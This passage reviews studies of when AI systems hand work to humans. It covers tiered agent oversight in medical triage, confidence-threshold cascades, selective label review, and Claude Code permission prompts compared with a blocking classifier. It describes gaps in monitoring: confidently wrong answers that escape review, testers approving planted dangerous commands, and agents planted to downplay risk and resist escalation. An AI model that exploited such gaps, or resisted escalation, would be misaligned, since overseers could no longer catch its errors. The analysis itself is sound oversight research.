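TAO had the best score on all five benchmarks with this model, and on four of the five with Gemini 2.0 Flash. With o3, it came second on MedSafetyBench and tied for first on SafetyBench. Some margins are very small. The 0.7-point lead on SafetyBench equals between one and two questions out of 200, well within the reported variation of about two points. The leads on Red Teaming and Medical Triage are larger, and TAO led on both with all three models.

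These scores measure the quality of answers and give little evidence of how well the system sorts cases. The triage benchmark, for example, tests whether a model makes the choice that fits a principle such as fairness or risk aversion. It does not measure how many emergencies the model would miss.

In the paper's text, MedSafetyBench's 1-to-5 score measures harm, so lower is safer, but in the tables higher scores count as better. The tables probably use a reversed scale, because nearly every method scored above 4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which on a scale of harm would mean that almost all of them readily complied with unethical requests. Two of the tests of TAO's parts used this benchmark, so the inconsistency affects how their results should be read.

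One of these tests turned discussion on and off. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, TAO scored 4.81 without discussion and 4.89 when adjacent tiers could talk and refuse escalations. It scored 4.91 with discussion only within tiers, and 4.93 with both kinds. Letting tiers refuse escalations thus did no visible harm on this benchmark, but the gain from it was small.

Another test varied the number of agents on the triage scenarios. TAO's accuracy rose from about 57% with one agent to 68.6% with six, then declined slightly. A simple majority vote levelled off at around 63% after three or four agents. This fits the evidence that models often make the same mistakes, which limits what extra votes can add. However, TAO's figures are for the best arrangement of tiers found for each number of agents, and selecting results this way tends to make a method look better than it is.

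Kim, Jeong and colleagues also planted agents instructed to rate risks as low and resist escalation. TAO's safety score fell as the share of such agents grew, but stayed above the scores of two other multi-agent systems.

On a test sample with Gemini 2.0 Flash, TAO's checks raised the average cost per case to $0.0013, about six times that of the model alone, and the time from 4 seconds to 19. Triage cases cost $0.0029 each with TAO, compared with $0.0001 for the model alone. A thousand triage cases would still cost less than $3, about the price of one human review in the radiology study. The wait of 23 seconds per triage case could be a bigger obstacle than the cost in an emergency department.

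### Six doctors and twenty triage cases

In a separate study of 20 triage scenarios, six doctors made their own decision on each case before seeing TAO's recommendation and a chart of how the case had moved through the tiers. They rated whether human oversight was necessary, how well the system had dealt with the safety risks, and how appropriate its recommendation was.

TAO alone chose the correct answer in 8 of the 20 scenarios, or 40%. With the doctors' feedback, it was correct in 12, or 60%. The feedback corrected four wrong answers and didn't change any correct ones to wrong. The doctors' own decisions were correct 51.8% of the time on average, so TAO with feedback did better than either TAO alone or the average doctor.

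With only 20 scenarios, this is weak evidence. If feedback were as likely to spoil an answer as to correct it, four changes would all be corrections one time in 16. TAO had scored between 58% and 62% on the full triage benchmark, far above its 40% here, which suggests that results can vary widely between small sets of scenarios. The doctors' low score may be due to the answer key as much as to their judgment, since experienced clinicians often disagree about triage.

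The study also did not test the main promise of tiered review, which is that doctors would see only the escalated cases. The doctors in the study saw every scenario, so the 60% reflects what the system can gain from feedback on all its cases. The study does not show how much of that gain would remain if the system chose which cases to send.

The six doctors agreed moderately on whether oversight was necessary. Their average rating had a reliability of 0.61, where 1 means perfect agreement. The reliability was 0.26 for the appropriateness of the recommendation and −0.10, which means no agreement, for the handling of safety risks. One doctor's rating of whether oversight was necessary would have a reliability of about 0.21, by the standard conversion. This makes escalation precision hard to measure, because a hospital would usually have one clinician to judge whether an escalation was necessary.

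Kim, Jeong and colleagues also examined when TAO escalated cases to a human. The final agent's confidence was typically higher in those cases than in the others. The system had rated most cases with a confidence above about 0.90 as high or critical risk. The confidence score refers to the risk assessment, so a high score can mean high confidence that a patient is in danger, which is a good reason to call a doctor. A system that escalated only low-confidence cases would leave many of these patients without human review.

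It also means that the length of the clinician's queue depends on how many serious cases come in. Better models would resolve more doubts but would not reduce the number of serious cases.

Both TAO and the three-pass radiology system worked on stored or written cases. Mount Sinai's *Orchestrated Multi-Agent AI Systems Outperforms Single Agents in Health Care* describes a 2026 study that comes closer to hospital conditions. It examined coordinated agents under simulated clinical traffic, where many kinds of tasks arrive at once. The team found that coordination helped the system keep working under load, and plans to test such systems in clinical settings with real-time patient data. The study is better evidence on whether tiers can handle the volume than on which errors they catch.

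### Cheap or strong models in the first tier

Zabolotnii and colleagues put the cheapest models first, but the tests of TAO suggest that it is better to start with the strongest. On MedSafetyBench, removing the tier 1 agents lowered the score most, followed by tier 2 and then tier 3. When Kim, Jeong and colleagues varied the order of the models, putting the strongest in tier 1 worked almost as well as using it in every tier. It improved performance by over 2% compared with less favourable arrangements, such as putting the weakest model first.

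Tier 1 had three agents and tier 3 had one, so the removal test cannot separate the importance of a tier from the number of agents in it. Putting the strongest model first also gives it more work, because every case passes through tier 1 and only some go further. Part of the improvement may come from this extra work rather than from the model's position.

A third comparison gave all agents the same tier's role, which avoids the problem of unequal numbers. Every version performed worse than the full system, with the largest drop when all agents had the tier 3 role and the smallest when all had the tier 1 role. This supports the value of broad early screening. But the comparison varied the agents' instructions, not the strength of the models, so it does not show which model should do the screening.

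A cheap first tier can save less money than its extra misses cost. In the invented chain from the previous section, a small model checks 10,000 actions at $0.001 each and catches 95% of the ten dangerous ones. Suppose a stronger model costs $0.02 per check and catches 99%, with the same false alarm rate. If nothing else changes, the cost of checking rises by about $190 and the chain stops 0.32 more dangerous actions on average. The stronger model pays for itself if a miss costs more than about $590, and a missed danger to a patient can easily cost more than that.

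In the radiology study, using a smaller model similarly added to the reviewers' work. When Kim, Lee and colleagues replaced o3 with the smaller o4-mini in the three-pass design, precision fell from 15.9% to 8.1%. The system found 12 real errors instead of 14, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures imply that a person would have to read about 148 reports instead of 88. At $3 each, the extra 60 reviews would cost $180. Switching models could have saved at most $5.58, the total cost of the models in the original design.

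The cheapest model in that study, GPT-4.1 nano, was useful because it cleaned up the text and left the search for errors to o3. The cleanup removed false alarms caused by dates and other header text, but no later pass could find an error in anything it had cut. The cheap models in the proposal have a comparable role, since they route cases. In TAO, by contrast, a case stops at tier 1 unless an agent there flags it for escalation. The two papers therefore disagree less than the order of their models suggests, because a weak model does limited damage if it only decides where a case goes next and much more if it can end the review.

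A cheap model can also be good at a narrow task. The linear probe in Anthropic's classifier chain uses almost no compute and still works as a first tier. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) argues for small open models, typically with fewer than 7 billion parameters, which a hospital can adapt to its own triage data without exposing patient information. Privacy may matter more than price, because many hospitals hesitate to send records to an outside company.

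Keeping data inside the hospital can mean catching fewer errors. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review, describes a test on 120 radiology reports with 397 inserted errors. GPT-4o found 88% of the errors, while two open models that can run behind a hospital's firewall, Llama 3-70B and Mixtral, found 79% and 73%. The open models took 6 seconds per report, compared with 13 for GPT-4o. According to the review, models trained further on real clinical reports do better than larger general-purpose ones, so training may close some of the gap.

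However, results on inserted errors can be too optimistic. The same review mentions that one system performed much worse on real clinical data than on artificial test sets. Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, report that both a commercial and an open model failed at this task without examples to guide them. A hospital would need to test a candidate for the first tier on its own records, including a sample of those the model cleared.

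It would also need to decide how cautious the first tier should be. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) expresses this as a ratio, k, of how bad a missed emergency is to how bad an unnecessary referral is. A model should refer every patient whose chance of needing emergency care is above 1/(1 + k). If a missed emergency is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 1 in 10, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 in 100.

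To estimate the ratio a model follows in practice, the researchers ask it for the probability of an emergency and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. They also tell models to use a particular ratio and check whether the models' decisions change. TAO's instructions tell tier 1 agents to escalate when they are unsure or see warning signs, which leaves the choice of ratio to the model. A strong model that escalates only when the probability of an emergency is at least 1 in 10 could miss more emergencies than a weaker one that escalates at 1 in 100.

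## Experiments on when a model should hand a case to a person

Tiered Agentic Oversight mostly sent people the cases it rated as dangerous. A more common method is to send cases in which the model has little confidence in its answer. If its confidence is above a threshold, the answer stands. Otherwise the case goes to a larger model, and then to a person if the uncertainty remains high.

### The threshold rule

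*Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) traces this idea to C. K. Chow. In 1957 and 1970, Chow studied when a machine that reads scanned business documents should decline to identify a character. Researchers call declining to answer abstention, or the reject option.

Suppose a wrong answer costs L and a handover costs h. If the model is right with probability p, letting it answer costs (1 − p) × L on average. Answering is therefore cheaper than handing over when:

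p > 1 − h/L

If handing a case to a person is a tenth as bad as making an error, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

This version assumes that the reviewer never makes mistakes. If the reviewer is right with probability q, the threshold falls to q − h/L. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives this form for a small model that hands over to a larger one, and it applies equally to human reviewers. The six doctors who tested Tiered Agentic Oversight were right, on average, in 51.8% of the triage scenarios. With the same h and L, the threshold for handing a case to one of them would be about 42%, so a model that was 60% likely to be right should keep the case.

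### Why an overconfident model hands over too little

The rule depends on the true probability that an answer is right, but a system has only the model's confidence score. Suppose a model reports 95% confidence on 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. With a threshold of 90%, it hands over none of these cases, and all 20 errors take effect. A well-calibrated model would report 80% and hand over all 100.

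Shaikh shows that, at the threshold where answering and handing over cost the same, poor calibration adds at most L, the cost of an error, times the average gap between the estimated and true probabilities. An average gap of five percentage points thus adds at most 5% of the cost of an error to each case. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) takes a related approach, measuring calibration through the decision to escalate, with explicit costs, instead of through confidence scores alone.

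However, even a perfectly calibrated model's confidence scores may not help identify its wrong answers. If a model is right on 80% of cases and reports 80% confidence on every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its right and wrong answers all have the same score. Researchers measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

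### A small model, a large model and a person

In *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) tested a full chain of models that ends with a person. Their main experiment used two versions of Meta's Llama, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from four sets: ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (grade-school science), MedQA (US medical board exams) and MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams).

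The confidence score came from showing a model the question and the proposed answer and asking whether the answer was correct. The score is the probability the model gives to "yes", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The larger model can check the smaller one's answer this way with little computation, because it produces one word instead of a full chain of reasoning.

They then used 100 questions with known answers to fit a curve that converts raw scores into calibrated probabilities. The method also gives each probability a standard deviation, which shows how uncertain the estimate itself is. The chain works as follows:

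1. If the standard deviation for the small model's answer is too high, the question goes to a person.
2. Otherwise, the small model's answer stands if its calibrated confidence is above a threshold.
3. If its confidence is too low, the large model answers, unless its own standard deviation is too high, in which case a person does.

The last step has no threshold for the large model's confidence. If the estimated probability that its answer is right is 55%, with a small standard deviation, the large model answers, although it is wrong almost half the time. The standard deviation measures only how precisely the calibration examples determine that probability.

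Fanconi and van der Schaar choose the thresholds to minimise a single measure of risk:

risk = P(error without handover) + λc × expected computing cost + λa × P(handover)

The weights λc and λa express computing and handovers in units of one error. They set λa to 0.1, so ten handovers count as much as one error, and λc to 0.00001. Computing cost is the model's size in billions of parameters, multiplied by the number of tokens it reads plus five times the number it writes. (Tokens are the word fragments that models process.)

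If the large model reads 200 tokens and writes 300, its computing cost is 8 × (200 + 1,500) = 13,600, which adds 0.136 to the risk, while a handover adds 0.1. These weights make a person cheaper than a fairly short answer from the large model, which is itself a small open model. In the invented chain earlier, a person cost 100 times as much as the larger model. Fanconi and van der Schaar chose the weights partly to stop the system from always picking the same option, so their results do not show how the chain would perform at realistic prices.

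The first tests used the two models without a person. On ARC-Easy, a chain in which the large model checked the small one's answers gained 118% more accuracy per unit of extra computing than simply switching from the small model to the large one. On ARC-Challenge, it gained 38% more. On the two medical sets, any difference was within the margin of error.

The second test added the person and used 1,000 questions from each set. When the system handed a question to the person, it used their answer to update its thresholds. The chain accumulated less risk on both ARC sets and on MedMCQA than either model working alone with the option to hand questions to the person. The advantage was unclear on MedQA, and Fanconi and van der Schaar think poor confidence estimates were probably the reason.

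No people took part. The simulated "human expert" always returned the correct answer, which favours any system that hands questions over. The system also receives correct answers for its updates only on the questions it handed over. For the others, the risk formula estimates errors from the model's own calibrated confidence, so a wrong answer given with 95% confidence counts as 95% likely to be correct. If the confidence scores became too high, the updates would have little chance of correcting them.

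### Skipping the larger model

Zellinger and colleagues give every model except the last an upper and a lower confidence threshold. The system passes a question to the next model when confidence falls between the two, and abstains at once when it falls below the lower one, which saves the cost of running the larger model. They call this early abstention. It works because small and large models tend to do poorly on the same questions, so a very low confidence score from a small model may mean that the larger model will fail too.

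In one example, the final model abstains on 30% of questions. The small model can identify a fifth of these in advance, and the final model would also have abstained on 80% of the questions where the small model abstains early. The small model therefore abstains early on 7.5% of all questions, which cuts the computing cost by 6.75% but raises the overall abstention rate from 30% to 31.5%.

Across six benchmarks, early abstention reduced costs by 13.0% and errors by 5.0% on average, but increased abstentions by 4.1%. A combined measure of all three improved by 2.2%, though individual benchmarks ranged from 2% worse to 7.3% better. The gains were largest where computing was expensive and abstaining carried a small penalty.

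In these tests, a model that abstained gave no answer. If a person has to answer instead, the extra abstentions can cost more than they save in computing. For 10,000 questions at the invented chain's prices ($0.02 for a large model and $2 for a person), early abstention in the example above would save about $14 in computing but add 150 human reviews, which cost $300. Fewer errors could still justify the extra cost.

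### Grading answers with a guaranteed rate of agreement

Developers face the same choice when they grade AI outputs or label data for training. A model can pick the better of two answers for a fraction of what a person costs, so the developer has to decide which comparisons still need a person. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) set the confidence threshold to guarantee a minimum rate of agreement between the model's choices and people's.

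The method needs a calibration set, usually 500 comparisons that people have already judged. It starts with a very high confidence threshold and gradually lowers it. At each step, it counts how often the model disagrees with people on the comparisons above the threshold, then calculates an upper limit on the disagreement rate that allows for sampling error. It stops at the lowest threshold before this limit exceeds the permitted rate.

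Suppose the permitted rate is 15%. At one threshold, the model judges 200 of the 500 comparisons and disagrees with people on 20, or 10%. The upper limit is about 13%, so the method lowers the threshold. At the next threshold, the model judges 300 and disagrees on 39, or 13%. The upper limit is about 16%, so the method returns to the previous threshold, even though the observed rate is below 15%.

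With the settings Jung and colleagues used, the guarantee should hold for at least 90% of calibration sets. When they used the observed rate alone, with GPT-4 as the only judge, the system met an 85% target for agreement in 54% of 1,000 random splits of the data. When they used the upper limit and a chain of three judges, it met the target in 91% of them.

The chain starts with a small model, Mistral-7B, and escalates to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4. Each model has its own confidence threshold, calibrated on the comparisons that earlier models escalated. If GPT-4 is not confident enough either, the system abstains.

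Jung and colleagues found that the usual confidence scores were too high, even for GPT-4. To get a better score, they showed each model examples of how several annotators had judged other comparisons, asked it to predict each annotator's choice, and averaged the predictions. This reduced GPT-4's average calibration error on one benchmark from about 22 to 9.5 percentage points.

| Comparisons | Target for agreement | Share the models judged | Share left over |
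|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | 80% | 79.1% | 20.9% |
| Chatbot answers | 85% | 63.2% | 36.8% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 90% | 55.7% | 44.3% |

GPT-4 alone agreed with people on 77.8% of the chatbot comparisons when it had to judge them all. At the 80% target, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, which are much cheaper than GPT-4, made 88% of the chain's judgments. These models are now old, and current ones would probably cover more cases at the same targets.

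The guarantee applies to the judged comparisons as a group. At the 80% target, the chain would judge 791 of 1,000 comparisons, and people could disagree with as many as 158 of its choices. Nobody would review those 158, because the chain hands only the other 209 to people.

The cases on which models abstain are also harder for people. Jung and colleagues collected several human judgments per comparison. On average, 90% of annotators chose the majority answer on cases the models judged, but only 82% did on cases where the models abstained. Low confidence was partly a sign that the question was a matter of taste, which one more human opinion does less to settle.

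### Sending only suspicious labels to people

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) applies selective review to training data. Developers train chatbots on pairs of answers labeled to show which one people prefer, and large sets of such labels are expensive. In RLTHF, GPT-4o first labels every pair. The researchers then use those labels to train a reward model, which scores answers, and use the model to look for labels that don't fit the general pattern.

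For each pair of answers, the method subtracts the reward model's score for the rejected answer from its score for the preferred one. A large positive difference means that the scores strongly support GPT-4o's label, while a negative difference suggests that the label is wrong. The method automatically reverses the labels with the most negative differences and sends the next most suspicious ones to people. It trains a new reward model on the human labels and the most reliable GPT-4o labels, then repeats the process.

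| Dataset | Human labels used | Accuracy of GPT-4o's labels | Accuracy of the reward model after RLTHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpful and harmless answers) | 6% | 74.7% | 89.6% |
| TL;DR (summaries) | 7% | 78.8% | 88.0% |

Xu and colleagues also trained chatbots on the resulting data and had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judge them against a basic version. On HH-RLHF, the RLTHF chatbot won 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for a chatbot trained on human labels alone and 52.5% for one trained on data in which people labelled the same number of pairs, chosen at random. On TL;DR, the figures were 62.3%, 60.2% and 59.8%.

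The choice of pairs clearly mattered, but the saving is less certain than the 6% and 7% suggest. Xu and colleagues took the labels for the suspicious pairs from the existing datasets instead of asking people to label them. They had first trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed those that conflicted with its scores, which changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They treated the resulting labels as the correct human labels throughout.

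RLTHF used corrected labels because the original ones contained many errors, and a chatbot trained on the corrected labels did perform better. But the correction required a full set of human labels, and it probably made the labels easier for another reward model to learn. Real labellers would make more mistakes than these simulated ones, especially on the hard pairs that RLTHF sends them.

Unlike a confidence threshold, RLTHF can find a wrong label that GPT-4o gave with full confidence, provided that the label conflicts with the pattern in the others. It misses mistakes that GPT-4o makes consistently, because the reward model learns them as part of the pattern. Xu and colleagues guard against this by asking people to check a sample (less than 0.1% of the data) from the labels that look most reliable.

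### Errors made with high confidence

All these methods assume that the cases that need a person are the ones that look doubtful. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent support for this, although it sends doubtful cases to a stronger model instead of a person. JEV is a cheap commercial model that returns only a decision and its probabilities. When its confidence was too low, the case went to GPT-6. On 1,610 pairs of answers, this system escalated 31% and was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost.

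The same study measured how many errors each model made with at least 90% confidence. A person who reviewed only the cases below 90% would never see these errors, which limits the share of errors that even a perfect reviewer could catch. RewardBench covers ordinary preferences between answers, and JudgeBench covers harder questions of correctness.

| Model | Confident share of errors, RewardBench | Confident share of errors, JudgeBench | Highest possible catch rate |
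|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 21% | 12% | 79% and 88% |
| GPT-6 | 41% | 25% | 59% and 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 68% | 47% and 32% |

GPT-6 was far more accurate than JEV on JudgeBench (93.1% against 78.6%), but it made a larger share of its errors with high confidence. A better model therefore leaves fewer errors for a person to find, but its confidence may be less useful for finding them. Raising the confidence threshold for handing over a case would catch more of these errors, but a person would have to review more cases.

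Adding a second model may not help with these errors. JEV reported full confidence on 2,332 items across three benchmarks and was right on 97.8% of them. GPT-6 was right or wrong on the same items as JEV, with only two exceptions, so it would have confirmed nearly all of JEV's 50 or so errors. Some of these are probably mistakes in the answer key. When a person checked part of one benchmark, the evidence did not support the labels on 24 of the 26 items that both models had "missed".

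Shaikh simulated what happens as confident errors become more common. When none of the small model's failures looked like successes, the system handed over 47% of cases and reached 95.2% accuracy. When 30% of the failures looked like successes, accuracy fell to 85.7% and handovers fell to 37%. A team that tracked only handovers could mistake that drop for an improvement. In a separate test on 257 programming tasks, the larger model also failed on 43 of the 97 tasks that the smaller one got wrong, so even a correct decision to escalate often led to another wrong answer.

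In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether confidence can show when people are needed. They had 416 paid raters judge 3,957 items, for example whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. They chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes. Groups of three raters were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 65.3%.

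People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the items, while Sonnet was right and people wrong on 15.5%. A system that used the correct answer whenever either gave one would have been right 78.0% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy was on average 0.3 points below that of the people or the model alone, whichever was more accurate.

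The confidence scores helped identify wrong answers, but not well enough to decide which cases a person should review. Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73, and that of Google's Gemini 0.68. Adjusting the scores improved their overall calibration but did not reliably make them better at identifying errors. Shi and colleagues warn that routing cases by confidence may keep confidently wrong answers from reaching human review.

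The person may also become less able to correct the model if the handover includes its suggestions. Without help, the raters were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. When they saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, this fell to 20.6%, while their accuracy rose on items that Sonnet got right. The design does not establish that the suggestions caused the change, but automation bias would produce this pattern.

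These raters were crowdworkers, and it might be easier to make good use of specialists. Still, the results weaken the case for escalating on confidence alone. Confidence works better for deciding when a cheap model needs a stronger one, as in the JEV study, than for finding errors that only a person would notice.

### When new cases differ from the calibration set

The guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* holds only if new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Jung and colleagues tested what happens when they differ by calibrating the system on answers from one group of chatbots and having it grade answers from another. This was a mild test, since the questions in both groups came from the same platform. The system still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, but it judged fewer cases, with coverage falling from 63.2% to 55.4% at the 85% target.

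Li and colleagues found that when JEV was at least 90% confident about which of two answers was better, it was wrong on 1.5% of pairs if the better answer was more elaborate, and on 7.9% if the worse answer was. A confidence threshold set on the first kind of pair would let through about five times as many errors on the second. On general answers without reference text, JEV's average confidence was 91%, but it agreed with human labels only 53.5% of the time, and its AUROC was 0.498, about the same as chance.

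New labels can correct a threshold if the confidence scores are still somewhat informative. In a live test on two new kinds of comparison, Li and colleagues used 100 local labels for each kind to set a cautious threshold, with an allowance for an unlucky sample similar to Jung's. The chain matched GPT-6's accuracy, but it escalated 74% of cases and saved only a quarter of the cost.

Those labels need to include cases that the model would have kept. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) treats the choice as a budget problem, in which reviewers decide which of the answers users will see most need inspection, instead of starting with the least confident. A simpler safeguard is to send people a random sample of confident cases along with the doubtful ones. Suppose a threshold is meant to keep errors among the confident cases to 5%, but the true rate has risen to 10%. A random sample of 100 confident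 cases would contain about ten errors. If the rate were still 5%, a sample that size would contain ten or more errors only about 3% of the time.

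## Approval prompts in Claude Code: how much people catch

Programmers who use coding agents know direct human review mainly as permission prompts. In manual mode, Claude Code shows the user a command and waits for a decision before running it. The user can approve it, reject it, or approve it and choose "don't ask again". Every command without a standing permission goes to the user, rather than only those selected by a confidence score. According to Anthropic, users face dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day, often in the middle of a project.

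Anthropic published its figures on these prompts in August 2026, when it announced that a classifier would replace them by default for individual and team subscribers. It sells the replacement and chose which figures to publish.

### What the usage figures show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic thinks many of them approve by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully users review prompts. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected every dangerous command and no others would approve 99.9%, more than real users do. A user who rejected 3% of prompts at random without reading any would have the same approval rate as one who read them all and rejected 3% for good reasons.

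Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, 13 times the rate for single commands. A user may reject a plan because it is dangerous or because they would like it done differently, and the figure does not separate the two. It also does not show how many of the accepted 61% are bad.

Users can also write rules that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written one, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A rule can allow just a single test command, but Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost any code. It does not state whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. If they are shares of all active users,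 nearly everyone who wrote a rule has in effect turned off the check on shell commands. If they are shares of users with rules, about half of those users have, or roughly a quarter of active users.

A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. These sessions have no direct review to measure. They may still have other protection, since some people turn off the prompts because the agent is in a sandbox where it can do little damage. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82.2% of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. Anthropic's figures do not show how many of the unchecked sessions ran in one.

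### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To measure what people catch at the prompts, Anthropic needed commands it knew were dangerous. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. They knew that it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it never ran the dangerous command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier.

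The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Little of this gap is due to chance, because with so many testers, the margin of error on their catch rate is about two percentage points.

The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed flat. Anthropic does not say whether it chose when to make the swap at random. If it did not, the testers who saw the dangerous command late may have differed in other ways, such as working faster and reading less from the start.

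Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 13.6% is an average across testers. It could mean that every tester notices about one dangerous command in seven, or that one tester in seven reads every prompt and the others read none. The difference matters to an employer, who in the second case could find the careful reviewers and give them the work.

### What people and the classifier caught together

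Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either people or the classifier could stop a command, the two together would have caught 943, or 89.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone.

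The testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, so the gain was smaller than it would have been if their mistakes were independent. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 6 (5%) of the 116 it missed. With independent mistakes, they would have caught 13.6% of those 116, or about 16. A difference this large between the two rates would then arise less than one time in 100, provided that the 1,053 commands count as separate cases. Anthropic does not state how many different commands it used, and a few that looked harmless to everyone could account for much of the overlap.

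Even a gain of six can be worthwhile when a mistake is expensive. If each session had 30 prompts and testers spent ten seconds on each prompt, they would have spent about 88 hours in total, or nearly 15 hours for each dangerous command that only they caught. At $60 an hour, that is about $880 per command, a low price for saving a production database. But every session in the experiment contained a dangerous command. If only one in 100 real sessions did, each such catch would cost about $88,000.

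Giving people the final say over the commands the classifier flags would do much worse. If the testers had decided on the 937 flagged commands as they did in the experiment, they would have stopped 137 of the 1,053, or 13%, slightly fewer than with no classifier. By the break-even rule for chains, this design catches more than direct review if the reviewer stops over 15.3% of the flagged commands. A person who saw only a few commands, each with a warning and a reason, might well exceed that rate, but the testers saw no such warnings, so the experiment did not measure their effect.

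### How far the result applies to real work

Real users may catch more than 13.6%, because the testers were working on code that was not theirs and would have lost nothing if a file were deleted. A programmer with a week of unsaved work in a folder has a reason to read a command that would delete the folder, and knows what is in it.

Other features of the experiment probably helped the testers. They knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. The planted command was clearly dangerous, and because it replaced an ordinary prompt, it may have had nothing to do with the task. When an agent proposes a dangerous command during its work, the command usually has a plausible purpose, such as freeing disk space before a build.

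The test also left out false alarms and suited the classifier, which Anthropic built to block destructive and irreversible commands. But for real users to match the classifier's catch rate, stakes and familiarity would have to lead them to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did.

Sessions without prompts also lower the overall catch rate. If dangerous commands were equally common in all sessions and people caught 13.6% of them wherever prompts were on, then with prompts off in a quarter of sessions, they would catch about 10% overall. Standing rules would lower this further.

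### Fatigue, automation bias and rare targets

Fatigue explains only a small part of the missed commands, although the fall from 17% to 5% looks like approval fatigue. If all the testers had stayed at the early rate of 17%, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143. The other 874 would still have gone through, so shorter sessions or fewer prompts would not prevent most of the misses.

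People also misjudge how carefully they read. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The respondents were volunteers describing themselves, not the testers in Anthropic's experiment, but a catch rate of 13.6% for clearly dangerous commands would be hard to explain if nearly half of all users read every prompt carefully.

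In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) compared how careful programmers felt with how careful they were. They had 36 programmers complete six small Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had a visible defect in two others, which made the automatic checks fail. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, such as a mishandled special case, and passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

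Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better sign of whether they had fixed the defect than their confidence was. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not.

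The study also tested whether a visible failure makes people more alert. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If this is right, a single success can undo the effect of a visible failure, and a user of Claude Code sees dozens of harmless commands between two dangerous ones. But the 1-in-11 figure comes from only six people, and overall, participants caught about the same share of silent defects after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%).

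Automation bias can affect even skilled people. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the software. Six readers are a small group, but the result is a reason not to assume that expertise protects a reviewer.

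With coding agents, skill does seem to help. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners in Python resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 20 professionals who took a company's data-science hiring test with an agent. Participants who delegated more to the agent completed more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, and they completed less of the test.

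Dangerous commands are also harder to catch because they are rare. People searching for something tend to miss it more often when it seldom appears, because they come to expect nothing and stop looking sooner. Anthropic's testers encountered one dangerous command in a whole session, and real users may go weeks without one. Rarity does not fully explain poor review, though, since two thirds of the tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* contained a defect and people still missed most of the silent ones. Neither study varied how often bad cases appeared, so the size of rarity's effect can't be determined from their results.

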